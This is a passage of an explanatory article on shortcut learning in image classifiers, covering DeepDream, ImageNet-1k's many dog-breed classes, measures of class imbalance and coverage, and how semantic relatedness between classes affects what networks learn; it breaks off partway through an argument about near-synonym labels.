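# Shortcut learning from overrepresented and semantically related training classes

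## What a shortcut is, and why the list of classes matters

An image classifier is a program that sorts pictures into a fixed list of classes, such as "Persian cat" or "grey whale". It learns from labelled examples, and it can score well by relying on something that merely accompanies a class, such as the grass under a cow. Researchers call this shortcut learning. The features a classifier learns depend partly on the list of classes. An early sign of this came from DeepDream, a 2015 Google program that filled photographs with dogs.

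*Inceptionism* (Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka, 2015) described the method, and Google soon released the code as DeepDream (Google, *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, 2018). The method uses a trained classifier, a neural network with 10 to 30 layers. Low layers respond to edges, middle layers to parts such as doors or leaves, and high layers to whole objects. DeepDream gradually alters a picture so that one chosen layer responds more strongly to whatever it already detects there. If a cloud looks slightly like a bird, each round of changes makes it look more like one, until a detailed bird appears in the sky.

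When DeepDream was applied to high layers, the creatures it produced were very often dogs. The essay *Why DeepDream Dreams of Doggies* traces them to the training data, which has 1,000 classes, about 12% of them dogs. Networks trained on photographs of places or cars produce other things under the same procedure, so the dogs come from the data and not from the method.

The number of pictures does not fully explain what appears in DeepDream images, though. *The Nine Lives of ImageNet* (Luccioni and Crawford, 2024) reports that 17% of the pictures in this dataset contain a human face, yet DeepDream images contain very few people. Only three of the 1,000 classes are kinds of people (scuba diver, bridegroom and baseball player), so the network gains little from features that tell people apart. Household objects also appear less often, even though many of the classes are household objects. The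 essay's tentative explanation is that all birds have eyes and beaks, while a saxophone and an umbrella have hardly any parts in common. Nobody has measured this, but it suggests that a feature becomes prominent when many classes can share it.

None of this shows that the network took a shortcut. A network needs a detector for dog snouts to recognize dogs, and DeepDream reveals which features a network has, not how it arrives at a label. The images of dumbbells that Mordvintsev and colleagues generated for the original post come closer to showing a shortcut, because they included muscular arms. An arm is not part of a dumbbell, and the engineers suspected that the training pictures had never shown a dumbbell without one. But the images don't show whether the network would fail to recognize a dumbbell lying on the floor.

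### How a classifier learns

A network turns a picture into one score per class, using millions of adjustable numbers, its weights. Suppose the classes are cow, horse and camel, and one photograph gets the scores 2, 1 and 0. The softmax function turns the scores $s$ into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{s_k}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

That gives 0.67 for cow, 0.24 for horse and 0.09 for camel. The cross-entropy loss is the negative logarithm of the probability for the correct label, so it is about 0.41 if the photograph shows a cow and about 1.41 if it shows a horse.

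Training changes the weights in small steps to bring down the average loss over all the examples. This is empirical risk minimization (ERM). Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, state it for any standard classification loss; with cross-entropy, the quantity that training brings down is

$$R(w) = -\frac{\log q_1 + \log q_2 + \dots + \log q_n}{n}$$

Here $n$ is the number of training examples, and $q_i$ is the probability that the network, with weights $w$, assigns to the correct label of example $i$.

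The loss depends only on the probability the network gives each correct label, not on why that label is right. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) illustrates this with a classifier that has to separate waterbirds from landbirds. Its training includes no instruction to use the bird and ignore the water behind it. The loss is also averaged over all the pictures, so a cue that works for 95 in 100 lowers it, and the five exceptions have little effect.

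### What counts as a shortcut

A shortcut is a decision rule that works on data like the training data but fails once an incidental cue no longer goes with the label. This definition follows *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020), which uses the cow as an example. Most photographed cows stand on grass, so a network that answers "cow" whenever there is grass will do well on such photographs, including ones it wasn't trained on, but will fail on a cow at the beach. The core feature, the property that makes the animal a cow, is its anatomy.

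The cow example comes from *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018), which shows how a commercial recognition service labelled three photographs of cows. For cows in a pasture, the service returned "cow" with a confidence of 0.99. For a beach scene, its top five labels included "water" and "seashore" but no animal. For another scene by the water, the only animal label was "mammal".

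Beery and colleagues also ran an experiment, which gives stronger evidence than three photographs. They trained a classifier to recognize 15 classes of animal in pictures from automatic wildlife cameras at ten sites in the American Southwest. Its error was 19.06% on new pictures from the same sites and 41.04% on pictures from nine sites that were not in the training data. Cropping the pictures to the animal lowered these errors to 8.14% and 19.56%, but the error was still more than twice as high at the new sites. The experiment shows that recognition worked much less well at new sites, but lighting and camera type also vary from site to site, so it doesn't show that the scenery alone caused the failure.

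In a toy task, Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network to tell stars from moons. The stars were always at the top right or bottom left of the image, and the moons were in the other two corners. The network did well on new images with the same layout but fell to random guessing when the researchers broke the link between shape and position, because it had learned to use position. At least three rules fit the original images (shape, position, and the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller), and no test on similar images can distinguish them. Telling them apart requires an out-of-distribution test, which uses data whose statistics differ from those of the training data. Network design also matters, since a convolutional network, the usual kind for images, could not have learned this shortcut.

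Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, find three definitions of a shortcut in use: a feature that fails when the data change, a feature with no causal link to the label, and a feature that tiny adversarial changes can break. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) formally defines a feature as spurious if it carries information about the target that the core feature lacks, but only during training. Position in the star-and-moon task would not count as spurious under this definition, because shape already determines the label and position adds no information, yet the network relied on position and failed. The first of the three definitions, failure when the data change, covers such cases.

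### Correlation, reliance and bias

Writers often use "spurious correlation", "shortcut" and "bias" as if they were interchangeable, which hides where a problem sits.

A spurious correlation is a statistical link in the data between a label and a property that does not define the class. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* distinguishes links that exist in the world, such as waterbirds living near water, from links that data collection creates, such as when only the waterbird pictures happen to have a photographer's signature.

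A model relies on a cue if changing the cue changes the model's answer when everything else relevant stays the same. A cue is a shortcut only if it correlates with the label in the training data and the model relies on it.

A bias is a pattern in the outputs, such as answering "dog" too often. It doesn't have to involve any cue, because a model may favor labels that were common in training.

A cue, such as a word, can correlate with a label even when a model doesn't rely on it. Ravuru and Srivastava studied MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs labeled by whether one sentence follows from the other, contradicts it, or does neither. The odds of the label "contradiction" are 2.86 times as high when the word "never" appears, but this doesn't show that a model uses the word. To test reliance, they had one language model remove a cue from an example while preserving the relation between the sentences,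 and had another check the edit. They then measured whether the classifier's probability for the associated label fell. They confirmed that the classifier BERT relied on nine of ten cues. For RoBERTa, trained on the same dataset, they confirmed reliance on six, and it was unaffected by cues for contradiction that BERT used. On sentiment classification, they found correlated cues but no reliance on them.

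### Why training favours some cues

A network often doesn't use the cue that best predicts the label, so accuracy on the training set is not all that determines which cue it learns. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, explain this with two properties of a cue. Predictivity is how reliably the cue indicates the label. For example, a cue that indicates the right one of two classes 90% of the time has a predictivity of 0.9. Availability is how easily the network can extract the cue from the input.

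One study used artificial datasets with two cues, held the core cue at a predictivity of 0.9, and varied both the predictivity of the other cue and how strongly the input amplified it. It compared networks with the statistically optimal classifier, which weights each cue only by how predictive it is. When the cues were equally predictive, networks relied more on the more available cue, meaning the one amplified more strongly. With enough amplification, they relied more on that cue even when it was less predictive. This bias was stronger in deeper networks, while purely linear networks were relatively free of it.

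The effect also appeared in images. When the colours of a circle and a square each partly predicted the label, a standard image network (ResNet-18) relied more on the colour of the larger object, even when it was the less reliable predictor. Hermann and colleagues also tested Waterbirds, a dataset in which the background usually matches the bird's habitat. Shrinking the background or removing its colour raised accuracy on birds shown in the wrong habitat. This is good evidence that networks rely on backgrounds partly because they are large and colourful, and not just because they are informative.

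In their theory, a wide two-layer network is more sensitive to the cue with the larger product $a\mu$, where $a$ is the cue's amplification and $\mu$ grows with its predictivity. For example, the network becomes more sensitive to a cue that is right 85% of the time than to one that is right 90% of the time once the first cue's amplification is about 1.24 times the second's. The derivation relies on several approximations, and the rule predicts which cue the network favors but not by how much.

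Cross-entropy loss makes it harder for longer training to correct the mistake. The size of an example's gradient on the score of its correct class is one minus the probability the network already assigns to that class. Once grass alone raises the probability of "cow" to 0.99, that gradient is a hundredth of its maximum, and pictures of cows on grass contribute little more to learning what a cow looks like. Only the rare pictures without grass, such as a cow on a beach, still produce a large gradient.

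The core feature seems to catch up with the shortcut in some cases but not in others. Li and colleagues observed that a network trained on coloured digits learned the colour almost at once, while the digit became dominant later. Adding random noise to the images strengthened the shortcut, and training on smaller batches of examples weakened it. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) studies a task where the true rule is "exactly one of two inputs is on", so neither input helps alone, and a simpler spurious cue is also present. The cue competes with the true rule and eventually suppresses it. The paper proves that the cue always dominates when its correlation with the label is as strong as possible. The supply of counterexamples may well explain part of the difference between the two studies, though they also differ in task and network.

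*Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (Lim, Kim and Moon, 2026) connects availability to the make-up of the training set. It models the data as clusters of examples that share some property, and analyses a linear network. What the network learns splits into directions, each with an eigenvalue $\lambda$. The remaining error along a direction shrinks as $e^{-\eta\lambda t}$, where $t$ is training time and $\eta$ is the learning rate, so doubling the eigenvalue halves the time needed to reduce the error by a given factor. Directions that point towards large clusters have large eigenvalues, while those that separate nearby clusters have small ones. The network therefore learns widely shared properties early and fine distinctions late.

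This seems to conflict with the finding that linear networks are nearly unbiased, but Hermann and colleagues varied how strongly the input amplifies a cue, whereas Lim and colleagues varied how many examples share it. A large cluster in Lim and colleagues' model is a group of examples that share an incidental cue, not a class. In one of their datasets, for example, dark-furred cats make up 95% of the cats. Applying the result to large families of similar classes therefore requires a further argument.

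### ImageNet-1k and WordNet

Much of the evidence on that further step comes from ImageNet, the dataset behind DeepDream's dogs. It contains 14,197,122 pictures under 21,841 concepts from WordNet, a database that groups English synonyms into entries ("synsets") and arranges the entries in a hierarchy. In that hierarchy, a greyhound is a kind of dog, a dog a kind of mammal, and a mammal a kind of animal.

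ImageNet-1k is the subset of ImageNet used for a yearly competition, and *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes how it was built. Since 2012 it has had 1,000 classes and 1,281,167 training pictures, between 732 and 1,300 per class, plus 50 validation pictures for each class. Every picture has exactly one label. No class is an ancestor of another in the hierarchy, so the list contains breeds of dog but no class "dog". "Dog" is a superclass, a broader category that contains several classes. ImageNet's *1000 synsets for Task 2 (same as in ILSVRC2012)* lists English setter and Great Dane alongside grey whale and porcupine. In 2012 the organizers replaced 90 other classes with dog breeds to test whether programs could make finer distinctions. No single breed has an unusual number of pictures, but dogs are overrepresented as a group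 because 120 of the 1,000 classes are now breeds.

The competition became the field's main benchmark. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) lists the winners' top-5 error, the share of pictures for which the correct label is missing from a program's five best guesses. This error fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 2.25% in 2017. But the organizers gathered the test pictures in much the same way as the training pictures, so a shortcut that works on one set tends to work on the other. We therefore can't tell from the falling error how much of the progress depends on shortcuts.

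ImageNet-1k has many dog classes, and they are close to one another in meaning and appearance. These properties can occur separately. A dataset might contain many kinds of tools that look nothing alike, or just two breeds of terrier among hundreds of unrelated objects. The question is whether overrepresentation, closeness in meaning, or only the combination of the two makes a classifier more likely to rely on shortcuts, and by how much.

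## What it means for a class to be overrepresented

A class or a family of classes can be overrepresented in four ways. It can have more examples than the others. It can be a superclass that contains an unusually large share of the classes. Its examples can vary more in appearance than the same number of examples from another class. Or it can appear unusually often with one attribute, as cows do with grass. A dataset that is even in one of these respects can be very uneven in another.

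| What differs | Measure | Value in an even dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Examples per class | Imbalance ratio: size of the largest class divided by size of the smallest | 1 |
| Classes per superclass | The superclass's share of all classes | Depends on which superclasses one compares |
| Variety within a class | Volume or intrinsic dimension of the class's examples | The same for every class |
| Pairing with an attribute | Coverage: share of the class's examples that show the attribute | The same for every class |

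### Examples per class

Most research on imbalance concerns class imbalance, which is usually measured by the imbalance ratio, the size of the largest class divided by the size of the smallest. The ratio is only about 1.8 for ImageNet-1k. ImageNet-LT, a version from which researchers removed pictures to study imbalance, has between 5 and 1,280 training pictures per class, a ratio of 256. Since ERM averages the loss over pictures, the largest class in ImageNet-LT has 256 times as much weight in that average as the smallest.

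A raw count overstates what extra examples add, because many of them resemble earlier ones. Ma, Jiao and colleagues (2022), in *Delving into Semantic Scale Imbalance*, describe a common correction, the effective number of examples:

$$E_n = \frac{1-\beta^n}{1-\beta}, \qquad \beta = \frac{N-1}{N}$$

Here $n$ is the actual number of examples and $N$ is roughly the number of distinct examples the class could supply. If $N$ is 100, the effective number is about 40 for 50 examples and about 99 for 500, so ten times as many examples increase the effective number only about two and a half times.

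Baltaci, Oksuz and colleagues (2023), in *Class Uncertainty*, tested how well the number of training pictures in a class predicts its error. They used CIFAR-100, a dataset of small pictures in 100 classes, and removed pictures until the largest class was 50 times the size of the smallest. Classes with fewer pictures generally had higher error, with a rank correlation of 0.82, but three classes with 323, 66 and 12 training pictures had very similar errors. Error correlated more strongly, at 0.92, with the uncertainty in the combined predictions of five networks, averaged over each class's training pictures. Class size therefore doesn't account for everything that makes a class hard. Uncertainty can't identify the other factors, because it rises with scarce data, ambiguous pictures and noise alike.

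### The dogs of ImageNet-1k

In *What can we learn from misclassified ImageNet images?*, Wen, Lekkala and colleagues (2022) used WordNet to sort part of ImageNet into ten superclasses. Their dog superclass has 116 classes, compared with 52 classes of bird and 8 of cat. Dogs stand out only in their number of classes, since their 145,273 training pictures average 1,252 per class, slightly below the dataset average of 1,281. The 2012 ImageNet competition also had a separate task of telling dog breeds apart, and *Fine-grained Categorization* (2013) describes one team's entry.

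Sources disagree about how many dog classes ImageNet-1k has. Wen and colleagues give 116, while the competition's class list has 118 entries for domestic dogs, from Chihuahua to Mexican hairless. The figure of 120 is exact for Stanford Dogs, a separate dataset described in *Novel Dataset for Fine-Grained Image Categorization*. Khosla, Jayadevaprakash and colleagues drew it from the full ImageNet, taking the most specific entries under the domestic dog and dropping those that mixed breeds, such as "puppy". For ImageNet-1k, 120 is best treated as a round number. The choice hardly matters, because dogs make up between 11.6% and 12% of the classes whichever count is used.

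This share has less effect on a classifier's top answer than one might expect. Take a picture that carries no information about its class. If class $k$ makes up a share $\pi_k$ of the training pictures, and the network gives it probability $p_k$, the expected cross-entropy loss on such pictures is

$$-\sum_k \pi_k \log p_k$$

This is smallest when $p_k = \pi_k$ for every class. With 1,000 classes of equal size, each class gets 0.1%. The best estimate for "some kind of dog" is therefore 12%, because there are 120 breeds, but each breed gets the same probability as grey whale or porcupine. The real class sizes would give similar values, from 0.06% for the smallest classes to 0.10% for the largest.

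Frequency alone therefore doesn't make a breed the top answer. If small accidental differences broke the tie, the top answer would be a dog about 12% of the time, because 12% of the possible answers are dogs. This holds in the ideal case, but ordinary training doesn't include blank pictures, so a real network's answer to one could be quite different.

Merging the breeds into one class changes the result. The list then has 881 classes, "dog" gets 12%, and every other class still gets 0.1%, so "dog" is the top answer for any uninformative picture. That would be frequency bias, a preference for common labels that requires no cue in the picture. Some evaluations merge classes this way. *'Part'ly first among equals* (2016) tests ImageNet classifiers on PASCAL, which has 20 broad classes, and maps around 100 dog classes to PASCAL's single class "dog". Adding up the breeds' probabilities in such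 a comparison may reveal a preference for dogs that no single breed's probability shows.

### Variety within a class

Two classes with 500 pictures each can differ in how varied their pictures are. For example, pictures of birds in general vary more than pictures of swans. Ma and colleagues call this variety the semantic scale of a class, and call unequal variety across classes semantic scale imbalance.

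To compute it, they use the features of each picture, the list of $d$ numbers into which a network converts it before choosing a label. For a class with $m$ pictures, let $Z$ be the matrix with one column of features per picture, after subtracting the class average. The semantic scale is

$$S' = \frac{1}{2}\log_2 \det\left(I + \frac{d}{m} Z Z^\top\right) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{j=1}^{d} \log_2(1 + d\lambda_j)$$

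where $\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_d$ are the variances of the features along $d$ perpendicular directions. The determinant measures a volume, which grows with every direction in which the pictures differ. A class of identical pictures has a scale of 0. With two features, a class that varies in one direction with variance 1.5 has a scale of 1, and a class that varies as much in both directions has a scale of 2.

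Ma and colleagues then multiply the scale by a weight, which is smaller for classes whose average features lie close to those of other classes. They tested the weighted scale on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes of equal size, so class size can't explain why a network recognizes some classes better than others. For two networks, the correlation between a class's scale and its accuracy was 0.54 and 0.58 without the weight, and 0.79 and 0.81 with it. Different networks did worst on the same classes.

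This evidence is suggestive but not strong, because it covers only ten classes and the researchers chose the version of the weight that gave the highest correlation out of five. Much of the fit also comes from the weight, which measures closeness between classes, a separate property from overrepresentation, so the adjusted scale mixes the two. Giving more weight in training to classes with a small scale produced small but consistent gains, raising accuracy on ImageNet-1k by 0.8 to 1.3 percentage points for all eight networks tested.

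*Intrinsic Dimensionality as a Model-Free Measure of Class Imbalance* (Eser, Akbaş and colleagues, November 2025) proposes measuring class imbalance by intrinsic dimension, which doesn't require a trained network. The intrinsic dimension of a class is the smallest number of quantities that can describe its pictures without losing much information. Pictures of one mug on a turntable may have thousands of pixels each, but their intrinsic dimension is about one because the turntable's angle determines the whole picture.

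Their preferred estimate uses a geometric fact: in a space with many dimensions, a flat boundary can separate almost any point from all the others. They first discard directions in which the pictures hardly vary, rescale the rest to equal variance, and place every picture on a sphere of radius 1. A picture $x$ counts as separable from a picture $y$ if $x \cdot y \le \alpha\,(x \cdot x)$, for a threshold $\alpha$ below 1. For points that cover a sphere in $n$ dimensions evenly, the rate of failures is about

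$$p_\alpha = \frac{(1-\alpha^2)^{(n-1)/2}}{\alpha\sqrt{2\pi n}}$$

With $\alpha = 0.8$, the rate is 2.9% in 5 dimensions and 0.16% in 10. Measuring the rate for a real class and solving for $n$ gives the class's dimension.

The theoretical argument for the measure is that classes with a higher intrinsic dimension need more examples. To keep the error on a class below $\epsilon$, the number of examples must grow at least as fast as $(1/\epsilon)^d$, where $d$ is now the intrinsic dimension. Halving the tolerated error multiplies this lower bound by 8 if the dimension is 3 and by 1,024 if it is 10. The argument assumes that no picture could belong to two classes.

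Eser and colleagues ran a test on SVCI-20, a dataset that Baltaci and colleagues built to have an imbalance that class counts don't show. It combines CIFAR-10's animals and vehicles with the ten digits from photographs of house numbers, and all 20 classes have the same number of training pictures. A network's error was about 9 percentage points higher on the CIFAR-10 classes than on the digits when each class had 1,000 pictures, and around 20 points higher when each had 50.

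The dimensions estimated from 100 pictures per class ranged from 2.9 to 5.4 for the digits and from 6.6 to 13.6 for the CIFAR-10 classes, so the two groups did not overlap. Training more often on high-dimension classes raised accuracy from 77.96% to 79.02% with 250 pictures per class, and from 66.44% to 67.29% with 100. The second gain is smaller than the 1.4-point variation between runs of ordinary training.

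SVCI-20 is an easy test, since house numbers and animals differ in many ways besides dimension. The ranking looks less convincing within CIFAR-10. Trucks have the highest dimension and birds the lowest, yet classifiers usually make more mistakes on birds than on trucks.

Eser and colleagues also ran a control on a version of CIFAR-10 with unequal class sizes. Weighting classes by dimension raised accuracy from 71.6% to 76.4%, while the same weights in reversed or shuffled order left it at about 71.5%. But the usual way of making this version removes the most pictures from the classes at the end of the list, so trucks are also the rarest class, and the weights may have helped partly by coincidence. In the same control on CIFAR-100, the gain was smaller, from 38.9% to 41.7%.

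Ma and colleagues argue that classes with little variety are at a disadvantage because varied classes crowd them out, whereas Eser and colleagues argue that varied classes are at a disadvantage because the same number of pictures covers less of their content. The difference between volume and dimension may explain part of this disagreement, since a class can spread widely in a few directions or slightly in many. Still, corrections based on the two proposals can favour opposite classes, so variety doesn't yet give "overrepresented" a settled meaning.

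### How often an attribute accompanies a class

Coverage is the measure closest to a spurious correlation. Ahammed, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage-Aware Semantic Representation Learning for Underrepresented Visual Concepts*, define the coverage of a concept in a class as a share:

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\text{training pictures in the class that show the concept}}{\text{all training pictures in the class}}$$

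If the label for a concept is uncertain, a picture can count as a fraction between 0 and 1. In Waterbirds, coverage is about 0.95 for the usual background of each class and 0.05 for the other background.

Overall counts can completely hide a class's overrepresentation on one background. If the two classes of bird had the same number of pictures, half of all the pictures would show water. That would also be true if each class appeared on water half the time, but then the background would not help identify the bird.

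A difference in coverage between classes is a spurious correlation only if the attribute doesn't define the class. Nearly every picture of a crow shows a black bird, for example, but this high coverage isn't a problem because blackness is part of what identifies a crow. The formula can't be used to determine whether an attribute defines a class.

Ahammed and colleagues found uneven coverage in most of the datasets they examined. In CelebA, which has photographs of celebrities classed as blond or not blond, coverage was below 0.05 for 26.9% of the pairs of class and attribute. In CUB, which has 200 bird species and 312 attributes, it was below 0.05 for 67.2% of pairs and exactly zero for 53.9%. The researchers acknowledge that many of the zeros in CUB may be harmless, because some species never have certain colours or markings.

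To test whether balancing the classes would fix the problem, they also resampled the data to equalize class sizes. The ranking of pairs by coverage was almost unchanged, with rank correlations of 1.000 for CelebA, 0.996 for CUB and 0.993 for Derm7pt, a set of skin lesion pictures. The correlation for Waterbirds was 0.800, but with only four pairs, swapping two neighbours in the ranking is enough to produce that figure.

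Coverage is a share within one class, so adding or removing random pictures of that class doesn't change it on average. If 95% of the waterbirds are on water, doubling the number of waterbirds by repeating pictures at random still leaves about 95% of them on water. Equal class sizes therefore don't protect against a cue that is correlated with one class.

It is less clear how much low coverage harms what a network learns. Networks had weaker representations of an attribute in classes where it was rare, but rare attributes may also be harder to see. To test for a causal effect, Ahammed and colleagues removed the training evidence for 24 species-attribute pairs in CUB. For a network trained in the ordinary way to recognize attributes, the quality score fell only from 0.675 to 0.665, well within the margin of error. The network could still learn the attribute from other species.

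Looking at single attributes may also be too narrow. In *Compositional Attribute Imbalance in Vision Datasets*, Ma, Chen and colleagues measure how unusual a picture's combination of attributes is. They use CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text, to assign each picture a value for 20 attributes such as colour and texture. Within each class, they rank each attribute's values from most to least common, then add up the picture's 20 ranks to get a score. Rarer values add more to the score, so a white coat raises a dog's score if most of its breed is brown.

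A ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet-1k had an accuracy of 68.2% on the 30% of test pictures with the lowest scores and 21.7% on the 40% with the highest. This gap doesn't isolate the effect of rarity, because a picture with an unusual combination may also show a half-hidden animal or have poor lighting.

### Equal class sizes and 120 breeds

Suppose a dataset has 1,000 classes with 1,000 pictures each, and 120 of the classes are dog breeds. The dataset is balanced by class size, so corrections based on class size would change nothing. Baltaci and colleagues saw this on SVCI-20, where three such corrections had the same error as ordinary training, 22.04% with 250 pictures per class.

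Whether dogs are overrepresented as a superclass depends on what share of the classes they ought to have. They have far more classes than cats do. The same 120 breeds would make up only about 0.5% of the 21,841 concepts in the full ImageNet, so their 12% share here is 22 times as large. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) similarly describes the competition's classes as a skewed subset of the ImageNet hierarchy. But for an app that identifies dog breeds, 12% would be too low.

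Individual classes can be hard to recognize even when their superclass is large. A network that Wen and colleagues trained to choose among their ten superclasses identified 97.7% of dog pictures as dogs, the highest rate of the ten. A second network, trained to choose among all 253 classes in those superclasses, got the right class for only 63.6% of dog pictures, the lowest rate of the ten. Dogs as a group had plenty of training data, but each breed had no more than any other class, and the second network had to distinguish it from many similar breeds.

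Class sizes alone aren't enough to determine whether coverage is even, but they do show how a large superclass affects the whole dataset. When classes are the same size, the share of all pictures that show an attribute is its average coverage across classes. If nearly every picture of a dog shows a muzzle, dog muzzles appear in about 12% of the dataset, whereas a part unique to one class appears in at most 0.1%. The same holds for backgrounds. Khosla and colleagues note that many pictures in Stanford Dogs include people and indoor or other man-made settings. If sofas are equally common in pictures of every breed, they can help a network tell dogs from whales but not basset hounds from bloodhounds.

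## What makes two classes semantically related

A basset hound is closer in meaning to a bloodhound than to a grey whale. Researchers measure this closeness by the distance between two classes in a taxonomy such as WordNet, by how similarly a trained network represents them, or by how similar their images look. These measures often give different results, so two classes can be close on one and far apart on another.

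### Taxonomy, representation and appearance

The simplest taxonomic measure counts the steps $d$ between two classes in the hierarchy and turns the count into a similarity:

$$\text{similarity} = \frac{1}{1+d}$$

In a simplified hierarchy, greyhound and Great Dane sit directly under "dog", and dog and grey whale sit directly under "mammal". The two breeds are two steps apart, so their similarity is 1/3. Greyhound and grey whale are three steps apart, so their similarity is 1/4. Other taxonomic measures count the broader categories two classes share, or give more weight to specific shared categories than to general ones.

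A learned measure uses a trained network instead of the hierarchy. *Unsupervised Learning on Neural Network Outputs* (Lu, 2015) uses statistical patterns in the outputs of a network trained on ImageNet-1k to describe each class as a vector of 200 numbers. Two classes count as close if their vectors point in nearly the same direction.

The measures can differ widely, as they do for mushroom and cucumber. Cucumber is the closest ImageNet-1k class to mushroom by WordNet distance, followed by artichoke, cardoon, broccoli and cauliflower, presumably because this entry for "mushroom" means the food. In the network's outputs, the five closest classes are all fungi, such as bolete and agaric. A mushroom doesn't look much like a cucumber, so here the network's outputs match visual similarity rather than the taxonomy.

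Brust and Denzler (2018), in *Not just a matter of semantics*, compared five taxonomic and five visual measures of similarity across all pairs of classes in CIFAR-100. The visual measures ranged from pixel-by-pixel differences to how often trained networks confuse two classes. The taxonomic measures agreed closely, with an average rank correlation of 0.89, although they all rely on the same WordNet hierarchy. The visual measures hardly agreed, with an average of 0.17.

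The average taxonomic measure had a correlation of only 0.23 with the average visual measure, compared with 0.17 for a baseline that records only whether two classes are the same. Taxonomy correlated more strongly with which classes networks confuse, at 0.39 compared with 0.21 for the baseline. WordNet distance is therefore a weak proxy for visual similarity and a moderate proxy for which classes networks confuse.

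### WordNet orders meanings, not appearances

*BREEDS* (Santurkar, Tsipras and Mądry, 2020) explains part of this mismatch. WordNet is a hierarchy of word meanings, not objects, so it can group things by their function. For example, umbrella and roof are both "coverings", though they look different. The size of a step in the hierarchy also varies, because WordNet divides some categories much more finely than others. Its dog branch is 25 times as large as its cat branch. An entry can also have several parents, so superclasses taken straight from WordNet can overlap.

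Santurkar and colleagues therefore rebuilt the hierarchy by hand. They removed abstract entries such as "covering", put dog on the same level as cat and flower, and gave every entry a single parent. To check the result, they showed people pictures from two unnamed superclasses and asked them to sort new pictures into one or the other. People did this more accurately with the rebuilt superclasses than with those taken directly from WordNet.

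The rebuilt hierarchy can be used to test whether a network has learned a superclass or only the examples it saw. For instance, a network might learn "dog" from poodles and terriers and then have to recognize Dalmatians. In most cases, the networks' accuracy fell by more than 30% on the unseen classes, while people's accuracy fell only slightly. The two drops aren't directly comparable, since people chose between two superclasses at a time and the networks chose among 13 to 30. The networks' drop also doesn't prove that they took shortcuts, because a few breeds may not contain enough information about what dogs have in common.

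### Networks learn superclasses first

WordNet is an imperfect guide to appearance, but Malashin, Yachnaya and Mullin (2025) found in *Hypernym Bias* that networks learn to separate its superclasses before the classes within them. The researchers call this tendency hypernym bias. A hypernym is a broader term, as "dog" is for "greyhound".

Researchers trained four kinds of network on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet-1k in the usual way, without superclass labels. After each epoch, or pass through the training data, they mapped each predicted class to one of three superclasses: artifacts (522 classes), animals (398) and everything else (80). Classifying a greyhound as a Great Dane, for example, counted as the correct superclass even though the class was wrong.

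Choosing among three groups is easier than choosing among 1,000 classes, so the researchers needed a control. They sorted the classes at random into three groups the same sizes as the WordNet groups. With these sizes, about 44% of wrong answers should fall in the right group by chance ($0.522^2 + 0.398^2 + 0.08^2$), whichever classes each group contains. Any further advantage of the WordNet groups must come from which classes are grouped together.

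A ResNet-50 reached 95% of its best accuracy after 6 epochs on the WordNet superclasses, but only after 64 epochs on the random groups. Its best accuracy was 97.7% on the superclasses, 87.6% on the random groups and 79% on the individual classes. The same pattern appeared in all four kinds of network, on CIFAR-100, and in a language model that sorted texts into 14 topics.

Malashin and colleagues suggest that classes in the same superclass share features, which a network learns faster because they appear more often in training. This fits the earlier theoretical result that a network learns widely shared properties first. The researchers also tested two other explanations, that recognizing a superclass requires only a network's early layers or only the coarse detail in a picture, and found support for neither.

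The experiment mainly concerns relatedness and doesn't isolate the effect of overrepresentation. Smaller superclasses took longer to learn, which could be due to their size, but they are also more alike and so harder to separate.

Training time also affects the learned measure of relatedness. The correlation between WordNet distances and the distances between classes in the network's features rose rapidly during the first five epochs. It peaked at about 0.6 in the middle of training, then declined as the network moved even related classes apart. Two studies of the same network could therefore find different distances between the same two breeds just because one trained it for longer.

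Hypernym bias means that a network may be good at recognizing dogs long before it finds features that reliably separate one breed from another. The bias is not itself a shortcut, since a snout is a core feature of dogs.

### Relatedness, label overlap and co-occurrence

Closeness in meaning is easy to confuse with label overlap and co-occurrence. Label overlap occurs when a single object fits two labels that the dataset treats as exclusive. Co-occurrence means that two different things tend to appear in the same picture.

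| Relation | Example | Close in meaning? | Can one object fit both labels? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-grained classes | Basset hound and bloodhound | Yes | No |
| Label overlap | Sunglass and sunglasses | Yes | Yes |
| Co-occurrence | Bee and feeder | No | No |

A picture of a bee at a feeder has two correct labels because it shows two objects, and cropping it to one of them leaves only one correct label. A picture of a pair of sunglasses fits both "sunglass" and "sunglasses" no matter how it is cropped.

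Classes that often appear together in images can look similar even when they are semantically unrelated. In Brust and Denzler's comparison, the three pairs with the largest differences between taxonomic and visual similarity all combined "forest" with an animal. The animals were usually standing in front of something like a forest, so the visual similarity came from the backgrounds.

Co-occurrence can also produce shortcuts between classes that aren't close in meaning. For *From ImageNet to Image Classification*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2020) had people list the objects in 10,000 validation pictures from ImageNet-1k. More than a fifth of the pictures contained objects from at least two classes. For example, a pickelhaube, a spiked helmet, often appears with a military uniform. People tended to pick the uniform as the main object, but networks answered "pickelhaube". The researchers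 suspect that the networks had learned that uniforms are common in pickelhaube pictures but pickelhaubes are not common in uniform pictures.

ImageNet-1k has many pairs of semantically related classes. *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2024) identified 151 problematic classes in 48 groups. Some are near-synonyms, such as laptop and notebook. Sometimes one class includes members of another, as "tusker" includes many African elephants. Others name a part and its whole, such as space bar and computer keyboard, or things that mostly appear together, such as sea anemone and anemone fish. OpenCLIP, an open-source version of CLIP, was 73.5% accurate on the validation images of these classes and 86.6% accurate on the rest.

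### The label-overlap argument

Near-synonyms provide an unusually direct way to look for shortcuts, because they remove the core feature altogether. The argument has three premises:

1. Two labels name the same thing, so nothing about the object determines which label a picture has.
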